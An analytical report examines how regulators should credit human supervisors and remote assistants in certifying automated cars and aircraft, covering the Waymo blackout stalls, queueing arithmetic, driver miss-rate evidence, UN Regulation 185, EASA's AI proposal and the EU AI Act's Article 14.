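The table combines Waymo's account to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

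| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark, but Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
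| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that entered the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops in ordinary traffic jams. Some cars stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe the total as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, about 60 in all.

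The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so the backlog does not explain everything. Suspending the service also did not clear the streets at once. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, as The Voice of San Francisco reports, and cars returning to a depot could still meet junctions where the traffic lights were out.

Emergency dispatchers trying to get cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was hardest to reach when the city most needed it, because the cars' requests and the dispatchers' calls surged for the same reason.

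### Why a team that is usually large enough falls behind

Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars send 500 requests an hour, enough to keep about four people busy. If the requests arrive independently, only about 7% of them have to wait with a team of eight, according to a standard queueing formula.

Then a blackout makes each car send a request after every ten minutes of driving. At first that is 6,000 requests an hour, enough to occupy 50 people. The team of eight can answer only 960, so it falls behind by about 5,000 requests an hour.

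The queue can't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car does not send another request. After ten minutes, more than half the cars are waiting. Eventually about 840 are stationary and 160 are moving, and each car drives for ten minutes, then waits for more than 50.

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how long the answers took, but its count of 7,000 crossings at dark signals suggests how much timing matters. If every crossing had needed a 30-second check, and the checks had been spread evenly over 11 hours, about five people could have handled them. If half had come in a single hour, about 29 people would have been needed. Cars in a blackout all have the same problem at once, so staffing for average demand would leave too few operators at the peak. Operators in an alarm flood have a similar difficulty, since one fault sets off many alarms.

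A stopped car can also create more work by blocking the cars behind it. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that treats each car separately is poorly suited to that.

#### Waymo's changes

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. This is a better remedy than hiring alone. In the example, cutting requests back to one every two hours would do more than hiring 40 extra people.

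Waymo is reducing the human check on crossings when the streets are most chaotic. This increases the risk if the check was preventing dangerous crossings, but if the software was nearly always right, the check mostly caused delay. Waymo could show which is true by publishing how often assistants told a car not to go. The 7,000 crossings don't settle the question, because the company has not said how many a person approved.

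The new alerts and maps also deal with a kind of emergency that has already happened, but other kinds can strand the cars too. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Marking an area as blacked out would not have helped these cars.

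### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo's figures imply one assistant on duty for about 43 cars. In its letter to Markey, the company gave the numbers of staff and cars but called the ratio confidential, and SFCTA reports that it also declined to give the ratio at a city hearing in March. At 30 seconds an answer, 70 assistants working without a pause could answer each of 3,000 cars once every 21 minutes. Whether that is ample or barely enough depends on how often cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

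Waymo's letter gives an average response time of "a matter of seconds". Like an average takeover time, this figure reflects an ordinary day and doesn't show how long the slowest responses took, which is what made the blackout dangerous.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. This became widely known after an exchange at a Senate hearing in February, described in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo trains them in local road rules and leaves collisions and contact with the police to a team in the United States.

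Markey's office objects partly to the delay in communicating with overseas centres. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to those centres and 150 to its American ones. The extra tenth of a second would matter to a remote driver, but it is trivial for an assistant who takes seconds to answer. The objection about licences is stronger, because an assistant who misunderstands an American road sign can give a wrong answer even over a fast connection.

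### Experiments on remote supervision

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many vehicles one person can handle. They divide the time a vehicle can run unattended by the time the person spends on each request, and add one. If each car needs 30 seconds of help every two hours, the formula gives 241 vehicles. If the person also needs ten seconds each time to understand the scene, the number falls to 181.

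Even the lower figure is too optimistic, because it holds only if each request arrives just as the person finishes the last one. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to a model of one person supervising several drones. The number of drones the model predicted one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, mainly because drones waited for the operator to notice that they needed attention. A car that requests help avoids much of that delay, but only if its software detects that it needs help.

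Delay has a more direct effect on remote driving. In a 2019 simulator experiment with 28 people, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made people drive worse. A car travels 3.4 metres in that time at 25 mph, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit, so the limit is a sensible precaution.

Poor video causes similar problems. Jessie Chen and Jennifer Thropp reviewed more than 50 studies in 2007 and found that people did many tasks worse when the picture refreshed fewer than about 15 times a second. When the car is stationary, the assistant can wait for a clearer picture, so slow video is less dangerous than in remote driving. However, a power cut can also disrupt mobile networks, so the connection may get worse just as requests for help increase.

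### Rules in California and Britain

California updated its rules on automated vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California Assembly Transportation Committee, 2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. The DMV, the state's vehicle authority, can also limit the size of a company's fleet when safety requires it. That power could be useful because a fleet can grow much faster than the staff and procedures that support it.

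A separate state law gave companies until July 2026 to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. This would have helped San Francisco's dispatchers, but a deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car.

State legislators also considered setting a ratio in a bill, SB 1246. The California Legislature described a version that required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee described one that required one for every five. For 3,000 cars, those ratios mean 1,000 or 600 people on duty instead of 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars request help. The criticism is fair, because in the example above, one person for every five cars would provide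 200 people, four times as many as the blackout required, and about 196 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The version summarised by CalMatters instead requires enough communications capacity for the largest possible number of simultaneous remote sessions. This addresses the problem better, provided that regulators base the number on an emergency and companies also have enough staff to answer. A maximum waiting time, tested in a simulated blackout, would be easier to check.

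Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no ratio of staff to vehicles. When a car travels with nobody on board responsible for it, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Detection matters because a car that has misread a scene may not send a request for help. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that Britain prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements are in place.

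### Why driverless metros are different

Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since 2002, with a small control room supervising many trains. A conventional protection system tracks each train, calculates how far it can safely go, and applies the brakes if it goes too fast or too far, so safety does not depend on how fast the controllers respond. Because the track is closed to other traffic, the system does not have to deal with cyclists or a police officer's hand signals.

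If many metro trains stop at once, the controllers may also have a long queue of problems, but the protection system keeps other trains away while passengers wait. Stopping is not always safe, since a train on fire in a tunnel should normally continue to a station where people can get out. But the operator owns the whole line and can plan for that. A robotaxi that stops at a junction may protect its passengers but delay an ambulance.

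Conventional protection can fail too. In June 2009, nine people died when a Washington Metrorail train under automatic control hit a stationary train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect. The driver applied the emergency brake, but too late to stop. Investigators traced the failure to a particular type of circuit, so engineers could look for the same type elsewhere on the network.

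## Certifying learned automation that relies on a person: the UN driving rules and EASA's proposal

When engineers find a mistake in a trained neural network, they usually can't trace it to a faulty part, like Metrorail's track circuit, and check for the same fault elsewhere. They also can't be sure what other mistakes the network will make. An authority approving such a system has to ask what will happen when it errs, and manufacturers often answer that a person will step in.

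### Three ways to count the supervisor

A rule can count the supervisor as a safeguard and require less of the machine because a person will probably correct its errors. It can treat the person as a fallback and require the machine to check that the person is available before it hands over control. Or it can leave the person out of the safety argument.

ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in cars' electronics, bases its safety requirements partly on how easily the driver could control a hazard. Engineers rate each hazard for how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily people could control it. The ratings combine into a grade from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. The table shows how controllability changes the grade for a potentially fatal hazard in a common driving situation.

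| Controllability class | People able to avoid harm | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | None |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

The evidence behind these classes can be thin. The standard's guidance accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope as support for C2. That result shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of drivers would cope. To show 90%, a company would need to test 29 drivers with no failures. The guidance says that a test for 99% may need too many people to be practical.

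ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A neural network that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle may be working as designed, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such limitations and from foreseeable misuse. Like ISO 26262, it considers whether people could control the resulting hazard. UN Regulation 171 similarly relies on the driver of a Level 2 car, as Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS relied on the pilots.

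Level 3 rules such as UN Regulation 157 treat the driver as a fallback. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles, does not include a driver, so it does not require a system to monitor whether one is available. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, an "on-board operator" under these rules can still ask the vehicle to stop safely or change its route, but does not drive it.

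### Why much better software may be only a little safer

Bocharov (2021), in a presentation on Level 2 systems, described two ways they can be dangerous. A poor system needs constant correction, while a very good one leads the driver to stop supervising. A simple formula shows how much the second problem matters:

unhandled failures per km = failures per km × chance that the driver misses one

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The experiments on complacency support the direction of the change in drivers' attention, but the percentages do not come from them.

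| Software | Failures | Driver misses | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1 per 1,000 km | 1% | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Better version | 1 per 10,000 km | 15% | 1 per 67,000 km |
| Much better version | 1 per 100,000 km | 30% | 1 per 333,000 km |
| Much better version, if drivers stayed as attentive | 1 per 100,000 km | 1% | 1 per 10 million km |

Failures are 100 times rarer in the much better version than in the early one, but unhandled failures are only about 3 times rarer. A safety case that kept the old figure of 1% would overstate the car's safety by a factor of 30. In the better version, misses rise faster than failures fall, so the improved car is more dangerous than the early one.

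With nobody watching, the much better version would have one unhandled failure per 100,000 km, the same as the early version with an attentive driver. The driver makes the early version 100 times safer and the much better version about 3 times safer.

The miss rate can also rise when drivers stay just as attentive. Suppose the software makes ten errors per million km. Five are easy to spot, such as drifting slowly out of the lane, and drivers miss 5% of them. The other five are hard to spot, and drivers miss 55%. Drivers therefore miss 30% overall, or three errors per million km. If engineers fix all the easy ones, the software makes half as many errors, but drivers miss 55% of those that remain, or 2.75 per million km. Safety barely improves because drivers were already catching nearly all the errors that the engineers fixed.

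If engineers instead fix the hard errors first, the benefit is much larger than one would expect from the failure rate. Either way, a company must know which errors remain before it can apply one version's miss rate to the next.

### How much evidence a miss rate needs

A company needs to watch drivers handle about 300 failures without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%. If drivers missed exactly 1%, the chance that they would handle *n* failures in a row would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If drivers miss one of the observed failures, the company needs about 470 in total.

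A fleet that has one failure per 1,000 km will need about 300,000 km to meet 300 failures, while a fleet that has one per 100,000 km will need about 30 million km. The company could also fail the test through bad luck. If drivers miss one failure in 200, half the rate the claim allows, there is still a 78% chance that they will miss at least one of the 300.

A large fleet could cover 30 million km. Dutch owners drove about 24 million km with Tesla's Full Self-Driving in roughly two months after its approval, and at that pace they would reach 30 million in about 12 weeks. But the company would have to recognise every failure, including those that neither the car nor the driver noticed. It would also be collecting the evidence after it had sold the system. The evidence would have to come from many drivers, because 300 failures handled by a few careful ones would be weak evidence of how everyone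 else would perform.

A software update may invalidate a company's evidence before the company has finished collecting it. A company that updates its software every month could never complete a 12-week count on one version. It could reasonably argue that the old evidence still holds after a map correction, but that argument is much weaker after a network is retrained, because the retrained network may fail less often, in different places, or with less warning.

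Exposing a bad assumption takes far less evidence. If drivers miss 30% of failures, a test of ten drivers, each facing one failure, has a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss. A manufacturer that assumed a 1% miss rate can therefore find out quickly and cheaply if it is badly wrong, provided it tests people who are used to the system and do not expect a failure.

Near misses could provide earlier warnings once cars are on the road. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research to a UN working group that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The research tested how well the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving. This measure scored 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Regulators could use it to notice that cars are getting into more dangerous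 situations, but not to tell whether the software has got worse or the drivers have stopped watching.

### UN Regulation 185

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to systems that do all the driving while switched on, whether or not a person has to be ready to take over.

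The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A parallel global technical regulation falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States. Each country has to write that regulation into its own law, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives the forum its reasons.

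The formal notice to governments (United Nations, 2026) confirms that the regulation's number is 185, still in square brackets, and that its subject is "approval of motor vehicles with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the governments object within six months of 30 July 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of about a month, but the formal notice is the better authority.

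#### A safety case in place of fixed tests

A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and performs "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It has four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of the vehicle's life, and submit it to an audit.
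- It must write a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, and show that its test methods are credible.
- It must monitor vehicles in service and report serious events to the authorities.
- It must fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data about the automated driving.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense for learned software, because a manufacturer could train a network to pass any fixed list of tests without making it safe in other situations. But an authority then has to judge a long technical argument written by a company that knows the system much better. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no matching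 assessment provision.

The "competent and careful" driver standard, which applies to the machine while it is driving, is also open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance that lets manufacturers choose and explain their own method. One method is to simulate a reference driver and check that the car does at least as well. The reference driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and starts braking 0.75 seconds later, which is much faster than most people take over from automation. No such standard applies to the person who takes over.

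### When a driver counts as ready

Regulation 185 separates automated driving features that need a fallback user from those that do not. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a fallback user must be in the vehicle, so a remote operator cannot fill the role. The user must also sit correctly, be able to take over, and be touching the steering control before the handover is complete.

The system must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that if nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. The rules call this state a "mitigated risk condition", which is normally a full stop with the parking brake on.

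One test of readiness, in paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1(b), is whether the person's gaze is directed to "the driving task relevant area". Drafts said "a" area until a late amendment changed it to "the". According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance proposed alongside the amendment divides this area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument display. A look at one zone may be enough, depending on the system and the situation.

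If looking at the instrument display can be enough, a driver could pass the check without having seen the road. Looking at the windscreen is better evidence, but the BlueCruise crashes show that even this can prove little. ETSC's *Briefing* makes the same objection to the rules for Level 2 cars.

A made-up example shows why this check matters. Suppose a car issues 1,000 takeover requests and 100 of the drivers are not ready. The check detects 80 of them, and the car stops safely in all but one case. The other 20 pass the check, take the wheel and make a dangerous mistake. A perfect emergency stop would prevent only one of these 21 bad outcomes, while a check that detected 90 of the unready drivers would prevent about 10. But if the stricter check also wrongly rejected 5% of the 900 ready drivers, the car would make 45 unnecessary stops, some of them perhaps on a fast road.

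#### Proposals to tighten the test

In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed a stricter definition of a "suitably engaged" driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The driver would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The proposal would also let the driver's gaze move between several relevant areas instead of just one. The position requirement would address the case of the driver in Gothenburg who had her feet on the seat.

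Having the driver show an appropriate response is the most valuable addition, because what drivers do with the controls is better evidence of readiness than where they look. Much depends on which responses count as appropriate. Pressing a button on request shows only that the driver heard the request, while a few seconds of steady steering in the lane is stronger evidence that the driver is ready.

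The same group proposed several changes to the handover itself:

- The car would switch off films and other entertainment that it provides only during automated driving. This would not affect a driver's own phone or book.
- Warnings would grow stronger if the driver was not responding as expected.
- The car would give up control gradually as the driver took over, and could take it back if the vehicle was not under safe control.
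- If there was too little time for a handover, the car would stop safely and not attempt one.

Gradual transfer of control would help when a driver grabs the wheel after nine seconds and steers towards a car he has not seen. It could also leave a driver unsure whether he or the system is in control when he most needs to know. Simulator tests could measure that confusion before gradual transfer becomes compulsory.

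The last proposal is the most important, because it would stop a manufacturer from relying on the driver to handle a problem the car detects too late. Its sponsors considered the adopted text unclear on this point. The working group that will consider the changes will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, so cars may enter service under the original wording years before any stricter test applies.

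The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, supports the new rules but wants them to develop as evidence accumulates. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate the demands on people who must supervise.

### Learned software under the UN rules

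The regulation prohibits self-modifying systems, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. A car therefore cannot keep learning after approval and become different from the version the authority assessed. The ban does not stop the manufacturer from retraining the network and sending out a new version, which is how carmakers normally update learned software.

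Governments disagree about how to handle those updates. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a Dutch proposal for an "AI management system", under which authorities would audit how a company handles its data, training, testing and changes, with the aim of avoiding a new approval for every model update. Requiring full approval each time could delay a fix for a dangerous error, which is a good argument for a lighter process. But an audit of a company's procedures cannot establish whether drivers will still catch the new version's mistakes.

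Japan has raised separate concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Its October 2026 paper lists poor visibility into the model's decisions and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and then considering requirements specific to these systems. The adopted rules already apply to end-to-end systems, but regulators have not yet decided whether they are adequate.

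The draft guidance on test participants is also uneven. Under one passage, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tests should include a range of people like those who will use the system, not only engineers, and manufacturers are encouraged to explain how they calculated the number of participants. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that an April 2026 revision removed references to the number of users and to statistical sampling methods from another passage, on tests of the fallback response. The removal is odd because the number of people tested matters most for the fallback.

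The forum is due to vote on the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). The guidance can help authorities apply the rules consistently, but it does not create new obligations. An authority that wants a measured miss rate will probably have to ask for one when it reviews the safety case.

### EASA's proposal for aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should maintain the current level of safety.

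The proposal sets out a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. Manufacturers do not have to follow the specifications until EASA adopts a final version. EASA has also been revising the technical paper behind its approach and accepted comments on the latest draft until 12 August 2026.

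#### Levels of human authority

EASA classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps. The table follows its 2024 concept paper.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Suggests decisions or actions | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
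| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The 2025 proposal concentrates on Levels 1 and 2, where the safety argument depends most on a person. Advice from a Level 1B system can mislead a pilot through automation bias, even though the pilot has full authority to reject it. At Level 2B the pilot faces the supervisor's usual problem of watching a system that is nearly always right. Even full authority over a system is no evidence that a person will notice its errors.

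#### Learning assurance

Aviation software standards normally require engineers to trace every requirement to code and show that tests exercise all of that code. This works poorly for a neural network, because a single test image can exercise nearly all the code that does the arithmetic, yet the network may still get the next image wrong.

EASA's alternative is called learning assurance. Engineers first define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the runways, weather and lighting that a landing camera will meet. They check that the training data cover those conditions, and keep separate data for testing. They then measure how well the trained model performs on data it was not trained on and how much small changes in the input alter its output. Finally, they verify that the version installed on the aircraft's hardware behaves like the one they trained.

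In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a matching industry standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). It sets out a development process for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic equipment, and concentrates on models that finish training before they enter service. Such a standard gives manufacturers and authorities an agreed way to show that the engineering was sound.

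Learning assurance should reduce errors and make the remaining ones easier to understand, but it cannot show how pilots will respond to them. A model that passes every check with an error rate of one in a million therefore still needs a separate argument about what happens when it errs.

#### Requirements for the human side

EASA's framework addresses that question through human-factors requirements. The system should explain its outputs in a form the pilot can use, with the right amount of detail at the right time. It should monitor whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for and alert the crew when it is not. Designers also have to consider how the pilot and the system share an understanding of the situation and how each can catch the other's errors.

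An alert about unfamiliar conditions is probably the most useful of these, because it can show the pilot when to distrust a system that normally works. It will not catch every mistake, since a network can also be wrong in conditions its training data covered. Explanations have to be very short to help in an emergency, when a crew may already have more messages than they can use, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

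### Flying with one pilot in the cockpit

EASA has been cautious about assuming that a person can do more than the evidence supports. Manufacturers had been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. A study commissioned by EASA and led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre reported in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, there was no sufficient way to show that one pilot in the cockpit would be as safe as two.

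The researchers identified several problems. A lone pilot may fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing, has no colleague to check his actions, and has to leave the controls to use the toilet. The resting pilot may also not be fully alert after waking, a condition called sleep inertia that can last half an hour.

In the terms used for cars, the resting pilot is a fallback with a very long takeover time. The resting captain of Air France 447 took about a minute and a half to return to the cockpit. A lone pilot who was startled into pulling back on the stick, as one of the copilots was, would have had no colleague to question it for at least that long.

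Despite this finding, single-pilot cruise might still be safe with better automation, which could fly the aircraft through the first minutes of a failure and monitor the pilot's health. A cockpit with such automation would no longer require a prompt human response to that failure, so the case for a smaller crew depends on making the automation safer when it operates without the pilot's help.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds

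Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

Laws rarely name a specific human weakness. Because Article 14 does, companies at least cannot claim that they could not have foreseen the problem. But knowing about the weakness does little to correct it. In the 2008 experiment on a fault-diagnosis aid, warning people that the aid could be wrong had less effect than letting them see it fail. Article 14 also sets no maximum for how often overseers may miss an error.

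After the amendment of July 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. It will not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Instead, under the Act, the European Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under existing vehicle and aviation laws. Lawmakers chose this approach because both industries already had their own approval systems, and a second one could have produced conflicting demands.

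EASA's proposal is the aviation part of that process. Carmakers have no duty under Article 14 until the Commission writes an equivalent into the vehicle rules, and for now the UN regulations set most of the requirements for how a car deals with its driver. This indirect route could work well, because a specialist agency can turn a general duty of oversight into a test for a particular cockpit. It could also weaken the duty, because the requirements only have to be taken into account, not met.

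### One system, or a machine that is safe alone?

The best argument for certifying the person and the machine together is that they operate together. In the illustrative table, the early software with an attentive driver is as safe as unsupervised software that is 100 times better. A rule that every machine must be safe alone would also have banned most of the automation in today's airliners, whose autopilots hand over to the pilots when sensors fail. The 13 Airbus crews who lost their airspeed readings before the Air France 447 crash all kept their aircraft within safe limits.

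That approach works only if someone can measure the person's performance and maintain it. Airlines select their pilots, train them, limit their hours and test them regularly, yet Boeing's assumptions about them were wrong. Carmakers do none of this for their customers. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* quotes its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, who calls it "a recipe for disaster" to ask drivers to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. Crashes involving Level 2 systems give his objection some support, but they do not show how often drivers intervene successfully.

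Evidence of safety is hard to collect even without a human driver. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. But evidence about a machine alone is easier to renew after a software update. Engineers can replay thousands of recorded scenes through the new version overnight, but this does not test how a driver who has spent six months getting used to the old version will react to the new one.

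A machine may also depend on people even when it is claimed to be safe on its own. Waymo's cars had no fallback driver, yet many stopped in the road when remote staff could not answer quickly enough. In October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested that the UN rules might need requirements for how a vehicle performs when the remote support it expects does not arrive. A simple way to test the claim is to withdraw all help from people outside the vehicle and see what it does.

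The decision to rely on a person for safety should depend mainly on how much time he has and whether he gets a warning. If a driver has only a few seconds to respond to a failure and gets no takeover request, the machine should have to handle the failure by itself, because no one has shown that ordinary owners will respond reliably. Regulation 185 comes close to requiring this, and the proposal to stop the car when there is too little time for a handover would bring it closer. Where the person has minutes, as in many process plants, it is reasonable to rely on him for some of the safety.

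Certification should give only modest credit for a person's ability to respond when the automation fails. HSE's guidance for process plants already requires stricter evidence from a company that claims an operator's response to an alarm cuts risk by more than a factor of ten. The same limit would suit cars and aircraft because companies can test it. Showing that people miss fewer than one failure in ten takes 29 failures handled without a miss, while showing that they miss fewer than one in a hundred takes about 300. If the true miss rate were 30%, a test with 29 people would almost certainly produce at least one miss. A carmaker could repeat a test of that size after every major update, with owners who have used the system for months and do not know that a failure is coming.
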